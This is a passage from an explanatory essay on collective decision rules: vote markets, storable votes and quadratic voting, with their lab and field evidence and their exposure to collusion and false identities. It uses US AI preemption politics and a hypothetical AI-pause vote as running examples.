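Supporters tried again later in 2025 to add the measure to the annual defence policy law and failed, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over "burdensome" AI laws, but only Congress can override those laws. The White House and House Republican leaders hoped to make a third attempt by adding the measure to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

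Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection to the moratorium had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing." A draft bill from June 2026 offered something in exchange. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI systems for three years, though states could still have regulated how people use them. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. This resembles logrolling within a single bill, since each side may care more about what it gets than what it gives up.

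The draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It also reports that lawmakers wanted to attach AI provisions to the next defence bill, but these concerned chip exports. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

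None of this shows whether the moratorium would have increased total welfare. The 99 to 1 vote doesn't measure how much senators or their constituents cared, or show whether anybody traded votes. Some of the 99 may have liked the moratorium but seen no point in supporting it when it was bound to fail. A technology trade group estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, on its own assumptions. The figure doesn't measure what citizens would pay to keep their state's laws or to be rid of them.

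### Selling votes for money

C could have stopped the harmful deal by paying A and B. People could make such payments more generally if they were free to buy and sell votes. Rich people would have an advantage, but a market for votes has problems even if everyone has the same amount of money.

In Casella and colleagues' example of a three-person vote, Maud would pay $10 and Mary $12 to get one option, while Eve would pay $30 to get the other. If Eve bought both their votes for $13 each, she would win and all three would be better off. But Eve needs only one extra vote for a majority, so she has no reason to buy two. If she buys Maud's for $11, Mary's vote can no longer affect the outcome, so Mary would sell it for less. No price makes the number of votes for sale equal the number that people want to buy.

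Casella and colleagues therefore require supply and demand to be equal only on average. In their model, voters can choose at random between buying and selling, and if the orders do not match, the ones that go through are chosen at random. They assume that each voter is equally likely to be on either side of the issue, however much she has at stake.

In the resulting equilibrium, everyone except the two people with the highest stakes offers to sell. Those two either try to buy a majority of all votes or offer to sell their own. Nobody wants to buy fewer, because those votes would be useless if another buyer held a majority. So if any trade takes place, one person becomes a dictator, with enough votes to decide the question alone.

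The price has to make the person with the second-highest stake indifferent between buying and selling. Suppose there are 101 citizens and her stake is $250. If she sells her vote at price p, she receives p and still has an even chance that the dictator agrees with her, so selling is worth p + $125. If she buys 50 votes, she is sure to win, which is worth $250 − 50p. The two are equal when p is about $2.45, so a person can buy control of the decision for about $123.

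In an electorate of that size, a randomly chosen citizen has a 50.5 percent chance of getting her way under the vote market, since she has a small chance of being the dictator and otherwise depends on a coin toss. Under majority rule she has a 54 percent chance, because her own vote might be decisive. As the number of voters, n, grows, her advantage over a coin toss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the market but only in proportion to 1/√n under majority rule.

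The dictator has an unusually high stake, which makes up for some of the loss. Casella and colleagues find that the market can therefore do better than majority rule in a small committee where one or two people care far more than the rest. With 501 voters, though, the highest stake would have to be at least about 20 times the average among everyone but the top two. They prove that majority rule is always better once the electorate is large enough.

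This proof does not cover the pause proposal, where the people with the larger stakes are all on the same side. If citizens behaved as in the model anyway, the dictator would be one of the forty, and the side with the larger total willingness to pay would win. But the forty would also win if each of them would pay only $101, even though their total would be $4,040 against the other side's $6,000.

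Casella and Macé also describe a model by Casella and Sébastien Turban in which everyone knows how large the two sides are, and the person with the highest stake on each side may try to buy a majority of the votes. If stakes follow the same distribution on both sides, the minority wins about half the time in a very large electorate, however small its share of the voters. It would almost never win if the decision always went to the side with the larger total stake.

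### Vote markets in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested their model with 56 students at the California Institute of Technology, in committees of five or nine. Each student learned which of two options would earn her money and how much, but not what the others stood to earn. The students then had two minutes to post offers and trade votes before the committee decided by majority. Each group did this 20 times.

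Prices began above the predicted level and fell as the students gained experience. In committees of five, one of the two people with the highest stakes finished with a majority of the votes in 62.5 percent of rounds overall and 80 percent in the last set of five rounds. In committees of nine, where a majority required buying four extra votes instead of two, this happened in 10 percent of rounds overall and 20 percent in the last set.

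The researchers compared average earnings with what majority rule would have produced, using four sets of stakes for each committee size. The market did significantly worse in all four cases where many people had high stakes, and significantly better in only one of the four where high stakes were rare. Dictators were less common than the theory predicted, which reduced some of the losses.

Markets for votes can do better when each side's leader bargains over the decision on the members' behalf. In a later experiment, which Casella and Macé review, a minority of two faced a majority of three. When leaders bargained, the minority won less often than it should have, but the group still did better than under majority rule. When individuals traded freely instead, the minority won too often and the group did worse.

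Tomas Philipson and James Snyder proposed a market whose manager makes trades only if everyone in the majority agrees to sell. The minority's payment is divided equally, so each share must satisfy the member of the majority who cares most. In the pause proposal, the forty could afford this and still come out ahead. But if one of the sixty had a stake of $200, the forty would have to offer all sixty at least $200 each, or $12,000 in total. Winning is worth only $10,000 to the forty, so there would be no sale.

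A market also works better if each extra vote moves the outcome a little, instead of mattering only when it creates a majority. Citizens might, for example, set the length of an AI pause in proportion to the votes for it, so that 60 percent support meant a pause of 60 percent of a year. Dimitrios Xefteris and Nicholas Ziros found that under proportional rules like this, trading leaves every voter at least as well off in expectation as a ban on trading would, provided that voters' preferences are private and come from the same distribution. A laboratory experiment confirmed the average gains, but some participants lost over time. If voters know one another's preferences, trading can again make the result worse.

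Casella and Macé conclude from the research as a whole that logrolling and vote markets are typically inefficient, and that gains over majority rule depend on strong assumptions. They have more hope for rules that let each voter move her own votes between questions. Casella invented one of those rules, so she has an interest in the comparison, but she also helped develop much of the theory of vote markets that she criticises. They also object that voters on the losing side of every question have no valuable votes to trade, even though logrolling was supposed to help such voters.

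## What experiments and real uses found

Theory can show what storable votes and quadratic voting would do if people's stakes followed a given pattern and people used their votes well. It can't show whether real voters fit those assumptions. Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested both rules on political questions that Californians were about to face. In May 2016 they recruited 647 residents of the state through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and asked them about four propositions intended for that November's ballot. The propositions would have

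- allowed bilingual classes in public schools again;
- made state law enforcement check immigration status after an infraction and report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities;
- raised the experience teachers need before tenure from two years to five;
- required a public vote on infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion.

Casella and Sanchez had chosen these from ten options after a trial with 94 people, partly to avoid landslides. Extra votes are more likely to change a close result, so this selection gave both rules more chance to change the outcome, for better or worse.

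Each participant voted on all four propositions and then divided 100 points among them to show how much each one mattered. Participants then used one of two new rules, assigned at random. One group received a single bonus vote to use on any proposition. The other group used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which each participant chose four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or one worth 2, and could put only one vote on a proposition. Under exact quadratic voting with four credits, these votes would have been worth 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2, so the simplified version was close. To give participants a reason to choose carefully, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working in favour of any proposition that passed under the new rule.

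The researchers removed people who did not finish, failed an attention check or gave contradictory answers, which left 306 participants in the storable-votes group and 313 in the quadratic-voting group. All four results were the same as under majority rule. This is weak evidence because each person's votes came out of one budget, so each group amounts to a single observation. Casella and Sanchez therefore built 10,000 simulated electorates from each group by drawing participants at random, with repeats allowed. They ran the simulations under four assumptions about how people vote: as the participants did, as predicted by a statistical model of the participants, following theory, or following theory half the time and voting at random the other half.

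Each rule's score is its share of surplus. A rule scores 100 percent if the side with more points wins every proposition, and zero if it does no better on average than a coin toss. A score of 85 percent corresponds to an expected inefficiency of about 7.5 percent. The table averages the results over the four assumptions.

| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of surplus under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
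| Share of surplus under the new rule | 85% | 98% |
| Electorates in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Of those, electorates in which total value fell | 11% | 31% |

The two columns are not a fair comparison of the new rules, because majority rule already did much better in the quadratic-voting group and left less room for improvement. That gap came mostly from small chance differences on the immigration proposition. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the two groups, majority rule captured 89 percent of the surplus, storable votes 94 percent and quadratic voting 97 percent. Minorities won at least once in 18 percent of the pooled electorates under storable votes and 34 percent under quadratic voting. Total value fell in about one in seven of those electorates under either rule. None of the differences in average surplus were statistically significant.

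### How the Californians used their votes

The results were worse when the simulated voters copied what participants had actually done than when they voted as theory recommends. Among electorates in which a minority won, total value fell in 28 percent rather than 2 percent under storable votes, and in 36 percent rather than 14 percent under quadratic voting.

In the quadratic-voting group, 40 percent of participants chose the single vote worth 2, although in theory it was the best choice for only 24 percent. Suppose a voter gives the four propositions 40, 30, 20 and 10 points. With four credits and an exact quadratic rule, she should cast about 1.5, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4 votes. The nearest available choice is three votes worth 1.2 each, one for each proposition except the one she cares about least. If she instead puts a single vote worth 2 on her top proposition, she gives up all influence over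 the other three, which hold 60 of her 100 points.

In further simulations, Casella and Sanchez offset some of this by also giving everyone in the quadratic-voting group an ordinary vote on each proposition. The share of electorates with a minority victory fell from 30 to 19 percent, and the share that lost total value fell from 31 to 18 percent. The surplus hardly changed. Ordinary votes pull the result towards majority rule, and they mostly prevented minority victories that had little effect on total value.

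In the storable-votes group, 74 percent of participants used the bonus vote on the proposition to which they had given the most points. That was not enough to correct majority rule's one mistake, which was on immigration. On that question, 125 people were in favour and 129 against, but the supporters gave it more points in total. If opponents' points count as negative, the median was −2 and the mean was +2.85. The bonus votes should have helped the supporters, but 52 opponents used theirs on immigration and only 45 supporters did, so the opponents' lead grew from 4 votes to 11. Among the 23 people who ranked immigration first but used the bonus vote elsewhere, 16 were supporters. With numbers this small, that imbalance may be due to chance, but it shows how a few people who misuse their votes can decide a close question if most of them are on the same side.

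The larger limitation is that the study measured intensity in points, which, like equal budgets of voice credits, can't show that one person cares more than another about everything on the ballot. If the forty in the pause proposal cared two and a half times as much as the sixty about each of four questions, a victory for the sixty would still count as efficient. Participants also had no financial reason to report their points accurately. So the study is good evidence that these rules help people win on the questions they prioritize, but it doesn't test whether the side with the larger total willingness to pay wins.

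### Storable votes in the laboratory

Researchers can avoid this problem in a laboratory by setting the stakes themselves and paying people when their side wins. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) reports such an experiment with 182 students at the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, Los Angeles. Groups of two, three or six students voted on two or three proposals in a row. Just before each vote, each student learned her own stake for or against the proposal, a random number from 1 to 100. She had one regular vote on each proposal and as many bonus votes as there were proposals, to use whenever she liked. Nearly every session repeated this 30 times, with new groups each time.

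Compared with ordinary voting, storable votes raised the share of surplus by 38 percentage points in groups of two and by 4 points in groups of six. In groups of three they lowered it by 3 points.

Group size matters because two people with one vote each tie whenever they disagree, while three never tie. In groups of three, majority rule in theory already captures about 86 percent of the surplus, and storable votes can do harm because people may reach the last proposal with different numbers of votes left. A student who has saved two bonus votes can outvote two others who have spent theirs, even if the proposal barely matters to her.

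The surplus in each session came very close to what theory predicts, even though the students did not follow the predicted strategy. In a group of two with two proposals, a student does best to use both bonus votes on the first proposal if her stake is above 50 and to save both if it is below. The students more often cast one vote when their stake was low, two when it was in the middle and three when it was high. Two voters who could agree on a strategy beforehand would vote in much the same way, and in theory would capture 44 percent of the surplus, compared with 37 percent if each voted only in her own interest.

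The students correctly cast more votes when they had more at stake. In each two-proposal session, more than half of them departed from that pattern in less than 10 percent of their decisions. This is encouraging for practical use, since few voters will ever calculate an equilibrium.

Those students had no lasting allies or opponents. For *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella and colleagues put 167 students on committees where the same side was always outnumbered and disagreed with the majority about everything. Most committees had a majority of three and a minority of two. They decided two proposals, and each student had two bonus votes. In some sessions, everyone on a side had the same stake in a proposal, while in others each member's stake was drawn separately at random.

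| | Members of a side share the same stake | Each member's stake is separate |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions won by the minority | 22–26% | About 15% |
| Minority member's earnings, relative to a majority member's | 32–44% | 16–20% |
| Change in share of surplus from majority rule | +2 points | −10 points |

The minority would have won nothing under majority rule. (One session with separate stakes had committees divided five to four. The minority won about 23 percent of decisions there, and the −10 includes that session.)

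Letting the minority win sometimes did little harm when everyone on a side had the same stake, but considerable harm when each person's stake was separate. If the stake is shared, a side of two people with 80 each outweighs a side of three with 30 each, and such gaps are common. Separate stakes partly cancel out within a side, high against low, so the three more often have more at stake in total than the two. The pause proposal is closer to the shared case, because the forty all care a great deal and the sixty all care less. But even in the shared case the gain was only 2 points, when theory had predicted 7. Most of the shortfall came from sessions that should have been easier, in which members of a side could chat before voting or a single student voted for the whole side.

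### A bonus vote in student elections

These laboratory groups were tiny. For a larger test, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2010), in *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections*, attached a short survey to the 2006 student elections at two schools of Columbia University. Students who had just voted rated how much they cared about each two-candidate contest on a scale from 1 to 10. They also indicated where they would use one bonus vote, which was hypothetical because the researchers could not change the real election. The survey produced 276 usable responses from the School of General Studies (58 percent of those who voted) and 502 from Columbia College (24 percent).

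Bonus votes would not have changed any of the seven results among the respondents. In six of the contests, the candidate with more supporters also had the higher total rating, so there was no error to correct. The exception was the contest for academic affairs representative at Columbia College. One candidate's 230 supporters gave the contest an average rating of 4.9, and the other's 195 supporters gave it 6.1, so the smaller camp had slightly more at stake in total. It would have received more bonus votes, 38 to 30, but would still have lost by 260 to 233.

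Among all the students who voted in that contest, the same candidate won by a much wider margin, 1,060 to 634. If the average ratings were the same in the whole electorate as among respondents, the larger camp had about a third more at stake in total. Majority rule would then have chosen correctly in the real election, and wrongly only among the students who answered the survey. Surveys about AI could have the same problem, because the people who care most about the subject may be the most likely to reply.

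Casella and colleagues also drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each school's respondents. In the Columbia College simulations, the minority won at least one contest in 11 to 29 percent of electorates, depending on how students were assumed to use their bonus votes. Total value rose in 86 to 96 percent of those electorates. At General Studies, where opposing camps cared about equally, the minority won at least one contest in about 15 percent of electorates, and total value rose in at most 72 percent of those. If students there used their bonus votes as they had indicated in the survey, total value fell slightly on average.

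The survey also provides rare evidence on what voters know about their chances of affecting a result. At General Studies, more than 80 percent of respondents made a prediction about who would win the presidency, and about half of those predictions were wrong. The researchers estimated that only 1 percent of students at General Studies and 4 percent at Columbia College aimed the bonus vote at the closest contest. About a third aimed it at the most prominent one. The efficiency theorem for quadratic voting assumes that voters have accurate expectations about how close a contest is. These voters had little reason to find out how close the contests were, because student elections have low stakes, but voters in a national referendum may not know much more about the strength of feeling on each side.

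### Quadratic voting as a survey method

Most opinion surveys use Likert scales, on which people mark how strongly they agree or disagree with each statement and can exaggerate freely. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) evaluated an alternative, quadratic voting with a fixed budget of credits. Respondents have to learn this method first. Casella and Sanchez designed a simplified version partly because earlier quadratic surveys had relied on proprietary software and a training video.

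*I can show what I really like* reports two randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, one on public opinion and one on the design of a computer product. The public-opinion experiment tested people's survey answers by comparing them with how they divided a donation among causes. Quadratic answers matched behaviour more closely than Likert answers did, provided that respondents had enough credits to spend.

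In a separate experiment, researchers tested which survey method best identified people who cared enough about an issue to act on their opinion. They randomly assigned Americans to a Likert survey, a Likert survey with added questions about how important each issue was to them personally, or a quadratic survey. Both alternatives did better than the plain Likert survey, and the quadratic survey gave the most consistent improvement. But an importance question is much easier to add to an existing poll, so a pollster might reasonably settle for that.

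Researchers at the University of Illinois removed one part of the quadratic method at a time to see which parts produce its benefit. In preliminary results reported in Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022), neither a survey with a fixed budget and a constant price per vote nor one with squared prices and an unlimited budget did better than a Likert scale. The benefit seems to require both a limited budget and a rising price, which fits Hylland and Zeckhauser's argument against a constant price.

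These experiments support a narrower conclusion than advocates of quadratic voting might want. Predicting who will donate or act provides useful evidence about intensity, but it doesn't measure willingness to pay. Donations depend on income as well as concern. Survey respondents also have less reason to vote strategically than they would if their answers settled a policy.

### Uses outside research

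Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting in 2019 to rank bills that needed funding, and the state's legislature has continued to use it as a polling method. Taiwan has used it to help select projects in its Presidential Hackathon, a government competition for ideas about public problems. In both places, people were choosing priorities from a long list, and voice credits suit that task better than they suit a single question such as whether to pause AI.

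These uses show that legislators and members of the public can work with the rule, but they are weak evidence that it leads to better decisions. A list of winning bills doesn't show which bills would have won an ordinary vote, or how much winning was worth to supporters of the losing bills.

RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* describes a pilot in Harlem, where people voted online on local spending proposals. The sums were small, and one proposal, for $1,000, received 136 votes. The foundation, which promotes quadratic voting, concluded that the method was secure and practical enough for polls and local decisions. It said success depended most on whether people could access the vote and understand it.

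*Does QVSR Improve Policy RLE* describes a pilot in the Gabba Ward of Brisbane, Australia. Researchers randomly assigned citizens and policymakers to a quadratic survey or a Likert scale, a comparison that most real uses lack, and then examined how closely citizens' answers matched councillors' votes. The results are exploratory and intended to guide larger trials.

LessWrong, an online forum, had let members use quadratic voting to pick the best posts of past years. In *Do you want quadratic voting in the Final Voting Phase?*, an organiser of its 2020 review leaned towards keeping a simpler seven-button system, because a separate quadratic vote would add complexity. By then 175 members had voted with the buttons, 73 of them on five or more posts. A national electorate may need a good reason to learn quadratic voting if a forum whose members like such methods can do without it.

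In the Inclusive.AI study, participants voted on how AI systems should behave, using quadratic and weighted rules. Participants did not vote on how fast AI should advance, so the study doesn't show whether people who want a slower pace care more than people who want a faster one.

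## Collusion and false identities

Most participants in those experiments were strangers who had no chance to make agreements, whereas citizens voting on a pause in AI training would have months to talk, organise and make promises. The efficiency results for quadratic voting assume that each voter acts alone, but the squared price gives people a reason to act together. One person pays $100 for ten votes, while ten people who buy one vote each pay $10 in total. In general, V votes cost V² if one person buys them and V²/L if L people split them equally.

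### Sharing the cost of votes

A citizen acting alone ignores what her votes are worth to the people who agree with her. Suppose M citizens with the same stake u agree to count one another's gains as their own. One more vote from any of them is worth qu to each member and Mqu to the group, so each should keep buying until 2v = Mqu. Each then buys Mqu/2 votes, M times as many as she would buy alone.

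In the pause proposal, if a vote adds 2 percentage points to a side's chance of winning, each of the sixty buys one vote and they lose by 60 to 100. If seven of them collude, each of the seven buys seven votes for $49. Together they cast 49 votes, the other 53 cast one each, and the sixty win by 102 to 100. Six colluders would cast only 36 votes, and their side would lose by 90 to 100.

Each of the sixty colluders pays $49 instead of $1 and wins an outcome worth $100 to her. The outcome is worth $6,000 to the sixty in total but costs the forty $10,000. Quadratic voting still resists collusion better than the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, under which two of the sixty could overturn the result without paying anything.

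A single citizen can get the same discount by registering under several names, which is called a Sybil attack. With L identities, she buys L times as many votes as an honest citizen with the same stake. If one of the sixty citizens registers under 42 names and buys one vote under each, she pays $42 in total and her side wins by 101 to 100. Under her own name, 42 votes would have cost $1,764.

Each of her 42 names also receives a refund. The refunds total $105, so she makes a $63 profit as well as winning the vote. Someone with no interest in the pause could make money by inventing citizens who never vote.

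### How large a conspiracy has to be

A real electorate has far more than 100 voters, which might protect it. Weyl examined how many people would have to collude, whether they would keep to the plan, and how other voters would respond. He assumed the worst case, in which the colluders are the people with the most extreme stakes on one side and know one another's stakes. His numerical example was California's 2008 vote on same-sex marriage, with the fat-tailed stakes described earlier.

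A conspiracy can succeed with very few members if nobody else suspects it. In the earlier example of 10,000 voters, the favourite's lead of about 20 votes was safe because hardly anyone would pay the $400 needed to overturn it alone. But two people can buy ten votes each for $100 apiece, so any two opponents with stakes comfortably above $100 could reverse the result, and many such pairs would exist. If the distribution of voters' stakes has fat tails, Weyl estimates that three to seven people might be enough even in all of California. The largest conspiracy an electorate can withstand grows no faster than the tenth root of its population, so a thousandfold increase in population would at most double it.

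However, the members may not keep their promises. If one of the seven colluders in the pause proposal bought one vote instead of seven, she would save $48. Her side's chance of winning would fall by 12 percentage points, a loss she values at $12, so she would be $36 better off. Her gain from breaking the promise grows with the square of the number of extra votes the group asks of her. Weyl finds that this should limit collusion when the two sides are evenly matched.

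The temptation to defect does less to prevent collusion when one side is the clear favourite. If one of the two conspirators in the electorate of 10,000 has already bought ten votes, her partner can secure the win for $100. If the partner's stake is $150, she will pay, because backing out would lose her the whole prize. Even so, Weyl estimates that in the California example a colluding group would need nearly 100 members if each were free to defect. He adds that the authorities could trace such a group fairly easily, since its members would all be wealthy and opinionated.

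The strongest protection against collusion comes from other voters, who buy more votes when they expect a conspiracy because they think a tie is more likely. Suppose the favourite's supporters in the electorate of 10,000 expect two opponents with stakes of $400 each to join forces. Together the pair would pay up to $800, enough for 40 votes, so the favourite's lead has to settle near 40 instead of 20. That costs each supporter a fraction of a cent. In the California example, Weyl estimates the inefficiency from 100 anticipated colluders at about 0.5 percent, compared with 0.058 percent without collusion. Serious damage would take roughly a thousand colluders.

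False identities follow a similar pattern.

| California-sized electorate, fat-tailed stakes | Colluders needed to do real harm | False identities one person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else expects it | 3 to 7 | 1 to 2 dozen |
| Nobody else expects it, but members can defect | Nearly 100 | Does not apply |
| Others expect it | Roughly 1,000 | Hundreds of thousands |

Weyl concludes that quadratic voting is about as robust to collusion as ordinary markets, though his results on collusion, like his others, are approximations and not proofs.

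Quadratic voting is most vulnerable to collusion when stakes have an upper limit and one side is the clear favourite. Two unnoticed conspirators can then be enough to undermine the result, and their freedom to defect offers little protection. This is a problem for the theory because the theorem Lalley and Weyl proved assumes such a limit. The only remaining protection is other voters' suspicion, which works especially well in this case, but voters have to suspect a plot that its members are trying to hide.

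If a campaign falsely accused its opponents of colluding, supporters who believed the accusation would buy more votes than their stakes justified.

### Swapping credits

When voters have equal budgets of voice credits, a group can't get more votes by spending more, because its members already spend all their credits. They can still get more votes for their causes by spending credits on one another's. Suppose two voters have 100 credits each, and one cares only about the pause while the other cares only about a hospital closure. If each spends all her credits on her own cause, each cause receives ten votes. If each splits her credits evenly between the two causes, she casts about 7.1 votes on each, and each cause receives about 14.1.

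Two voters with one favourite project each can collude under quadratic voting by splitting their credits equally between both projects. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves that this increases each voter's influence by a factor of √2. More generally, if M people have M different causes and all split their credits equally among them, each cause gets √M times as many votes as its one supporter could have cast, so four people can double their influence.

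Unlike ordinary logrolling, this exchange creates extra votes, because a voter's first vote on any question costs less than her tenth.

In their fixed-budget paper, Georgescu and colleagues set a stricter test for collusion than Weyl does. Weyl assumes colluders will sacrifice their own money for the group. Georgescu and colleagues count an agreement as strictly beneficial only if the total votes for each outcome stay the same, no member pays more, and at least one pays less. They find two ways to pass this test.

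Opponents on the same question can save credits by agreeing to drop votes that cancel out. In the paper's example, five voters cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on a proposal, where negative numbers are votes against it. These votes add up to 3 and use 157 credits. If the voters instead cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1, the total is still 3, but they use only 5 credits.

People who care about different questions can also trade votes. Suppose Ann casts seven votes on the pause and one on the hospital, while Bo does the reverse. Each spends 50 credits. If they instead cast four votes each on both questions, the totals stay the same and each spends only 32. If they also spend the credits they saved, each can cast five votes on both questions, which raises each total from eight to ten. Georgescu and colleagues expect opportunities like this in almost any real group, since people's preferences never line up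 exactly.

This arrangement again depends on trust. If the voter who cares about the hospital takes her partner's 7.1 votes but spends all her own credits on the hospital, it gets 17.1 votes and the pause gets only 7.1. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) describes the same temptation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating even though both would do better if they cooperated. The paper examines quadratic funding, in which a sponsor tops up donations so that a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the donations. It finds that larger groups can still profit when some members cheat.

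The same is true of credits. If 100 people with 100 causes agree to split their credits equally among the causes, a member who keeps her word gains as long as more than 10 percent of the group keep theirs. She would gain more by cheating, but she can benefit from joining even if most of her partners cheat.

Yu and colleagues also simulated attacks on the voting rules used by Optimism, a blockchain network that rewards projects for work already done. In 10,000 runs, 133 voters divided money among 374 projects. Collusion changed the division much less under quadratic voting than under rules that used the mean or median of voters' allocations. But the attacks differed between rules. A small shift that may be harmless when dividing money could also reverse a close yes-or-no vote.

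However, *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Tamai and Kasahara that found quadratic voting less resistant to collusion than linear voting, in which votes are proportional to what people stake. That fits the arithmetic, since spreading a purchase over several people lowers the total price under quadratic voting but not under linear voting. Yu and colleagues recommend changing the voters often, so that nobody can count on a favour being returned. This is possible with a panel but not with a national electorate.

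### Remedies and their costs

Georgescu and colleagues see complete secrecy as the main remedy. If a voter can't prove how she voted, her partners in collusion can't tell whether she kept her promise. Payments have to be secret as well as ballots, because anyone who sees a bill for $49 knows that the voter bought seven votes. The running count has to be secret too, because Kovalchuk and colleagues show that people who vote last could otherwise use it to manipulate the outcome.

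But secrecy interferes with the policing that Weyl relies on. He expects the authorities to notice large groups and unusually large purchases, which they can't do without seeing who bought what. Secrecy also doesn't stop a person from voting under several names.

Identity checks deal with that problem directly. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without them in decentralised autonomous organisations, where people vote with digital tokens held in anonymous accounts called wallets. Most of these organisations give one vote per token, but some designers have proposed giving each wallet votes equal to the square root of its balance. Under that rule, someone who divides her tokens equally among n wallets gets √n times as many votes.

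Charging for each wallet does not solve the problem. If a wallet costs c tokens to set up and use, an attacker gets the most votes by leaving c tokens in each one, which yields 1/(2√c) votes per token of budget. With a fee of one token, someone with 10,000 tokens can fill 5,000 wallets and cast 5,000 votes, while an honest holder of the same amount casts 100. Quadrupling the fee only halves the attacker's votes. An organiser could charge each person more for every additional wallet, but would first have to know which wallets belong to the same person.

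Bennett and colleagues replayed 50 real proposals from five of these organisations. At Uniswap, which runs a market for digital currencies, an attacker would have needed about $303 million on average to match all the votes cast under the one-token, one-vote rule. Under the square-root rule, about $75,000 spread over many wallets would have been enough. In a single wallet, the same sum would have bought 0.4 percent of the necessary votes. The estimate assumes that honest voters would not have responded to the attack, although a visible attack might have led more of them to vote.

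A government holding a referendum could use its electoral register to guard against false identities. Online votes are harder to protect. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) reports that the European Union's digital identity wallet is not yet fully deployed. Proof-of-personhood systems are meant to give each person exactly one credential, but the paper finds that none has been adopted on a large scale. Bennett and colleagues point out that such systems may require face or eye scans, exclude people who can't or won't enrol, and allow attackers to buy other people's credentials.

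Fraud becomes collusion when someone buys a credential. If one of the sixty pays 41 indifferent neighbours a little over a dollar each to cast one vote for her side, she gets real votes for close to the price of false ones, and every voter is a real person who would pass any identity check.

Bennett and colleagues suggest a second safeguard, requiring a proposal to pass under two different rules. That would not help with the pause proposal. If the winner had to prevail under both quadratic voting and majority rule, the seven colluders would still succeed because they belong to the majority, and the forty could never win, even in an honest vote.

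Governments could also punish collusion, as many already punish vote buying and price fixing. Weyl suggests rewarding people who report it, which would add to the temptation to defect. After refunds, the plot is worth about $55 to each of the seven colluders, so a reward of $60 might be enough to persuade one of them to report it. In a large electorate, such rewards could be small compared with the damage they prevent. The main difficulty would be writing a law that covers the seven without also covering everyone who campaigns together.

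### Discounting people who vote together

Some designers of quadratic mechanisms have stopped trying to distinguish collusion from ordinary cooperation. In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) argue that deliberate collusion has the same mathematical effect as ordinary cooperation between friends or colleagues. The proof that quadratic funding is optimal assumes that people are isolated and selfish, so even weak social ties between honest people undermine it. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen would give more weight to support from people in different social groups and less to support from people who are closely connected.

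One early version, Cluster Match, pools each group's contributions and treats them as a single contribution. An organiser could do something similar with votes. The seven colluders pay $343 in total, which would buy one person 18.5 votes. If the organiser counts 18.5 votes for them instead of 49, the sixty have 71.5 votes and the forty win, as they should.

But suppose the organiser has noticed instead that the forty all belong to the same association. They pay $250 between them and have made no agreement about the vote. If the organiser pools their payments, they get 15.8 votes and the sixty win by 60 to 15.8. People who share an intense interest are likely to know one another and vote alike, so the discount can do the most harm to the minority that quadratic voting is supposed to help.

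Miller, Weyl and Erichsen found that Cluster Match did not meet their own definition of collusion resistance, and they designed a successor that does. The successor depends on accurate information about who belongs to which group. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025), a later work on a crowdfunding platform, presents a related rule that rewards support from different pairs of groups instead of individuals. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) proposes this rule as a framework for public decisions generally, including decisions about AI alignment. Those decisions would carry higher stakes than crowdfunding and a stronger incentive to hide a group's connections.

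### Parties, unions and employers

Braverman thinks collusion in voting is probably impossible to avoid, and observes that in politics it amounts to forming a party. Under voice credits, an ordinary party platform could work as a vote trade that benefits each group in the party. If a party unites four equally large groups that each care about a different question, it can double the votes for each group's cause by telling all its supporters to split their credits evenly across the four questions.

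Perfectly disciplined parties on both sides would move the result part of the way back towards majority rule instead of cancelling each other out. Suppose everyone voting on the pause proposal pays in dollars and counts the gains of everyone else on their side as their own. Each of the sixty then buys 60 times as many votes as before, and each of the forty buys 40 times as many. The forty still win, by a ratio of 4,000 to 3,600. But if the outcome were worth $200 to each of the forty, they would lose, even though it would be worth $8,000 to them in total and $6,000 to the other side. To win, they would need stakes above $225 each, when anything above $150 should be enough.

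Real parties and unions are less disciplined than that, and each member would be tempted to let the others pay. Weyl's estimates depend on that temptation. It may be weaker than he supposes, since people already vote, donate and strike when their own contribution makes almost no difference. A party or union with 100,000 loyal members would be far above his threshold of a thousand, even though everybody knew it existed.

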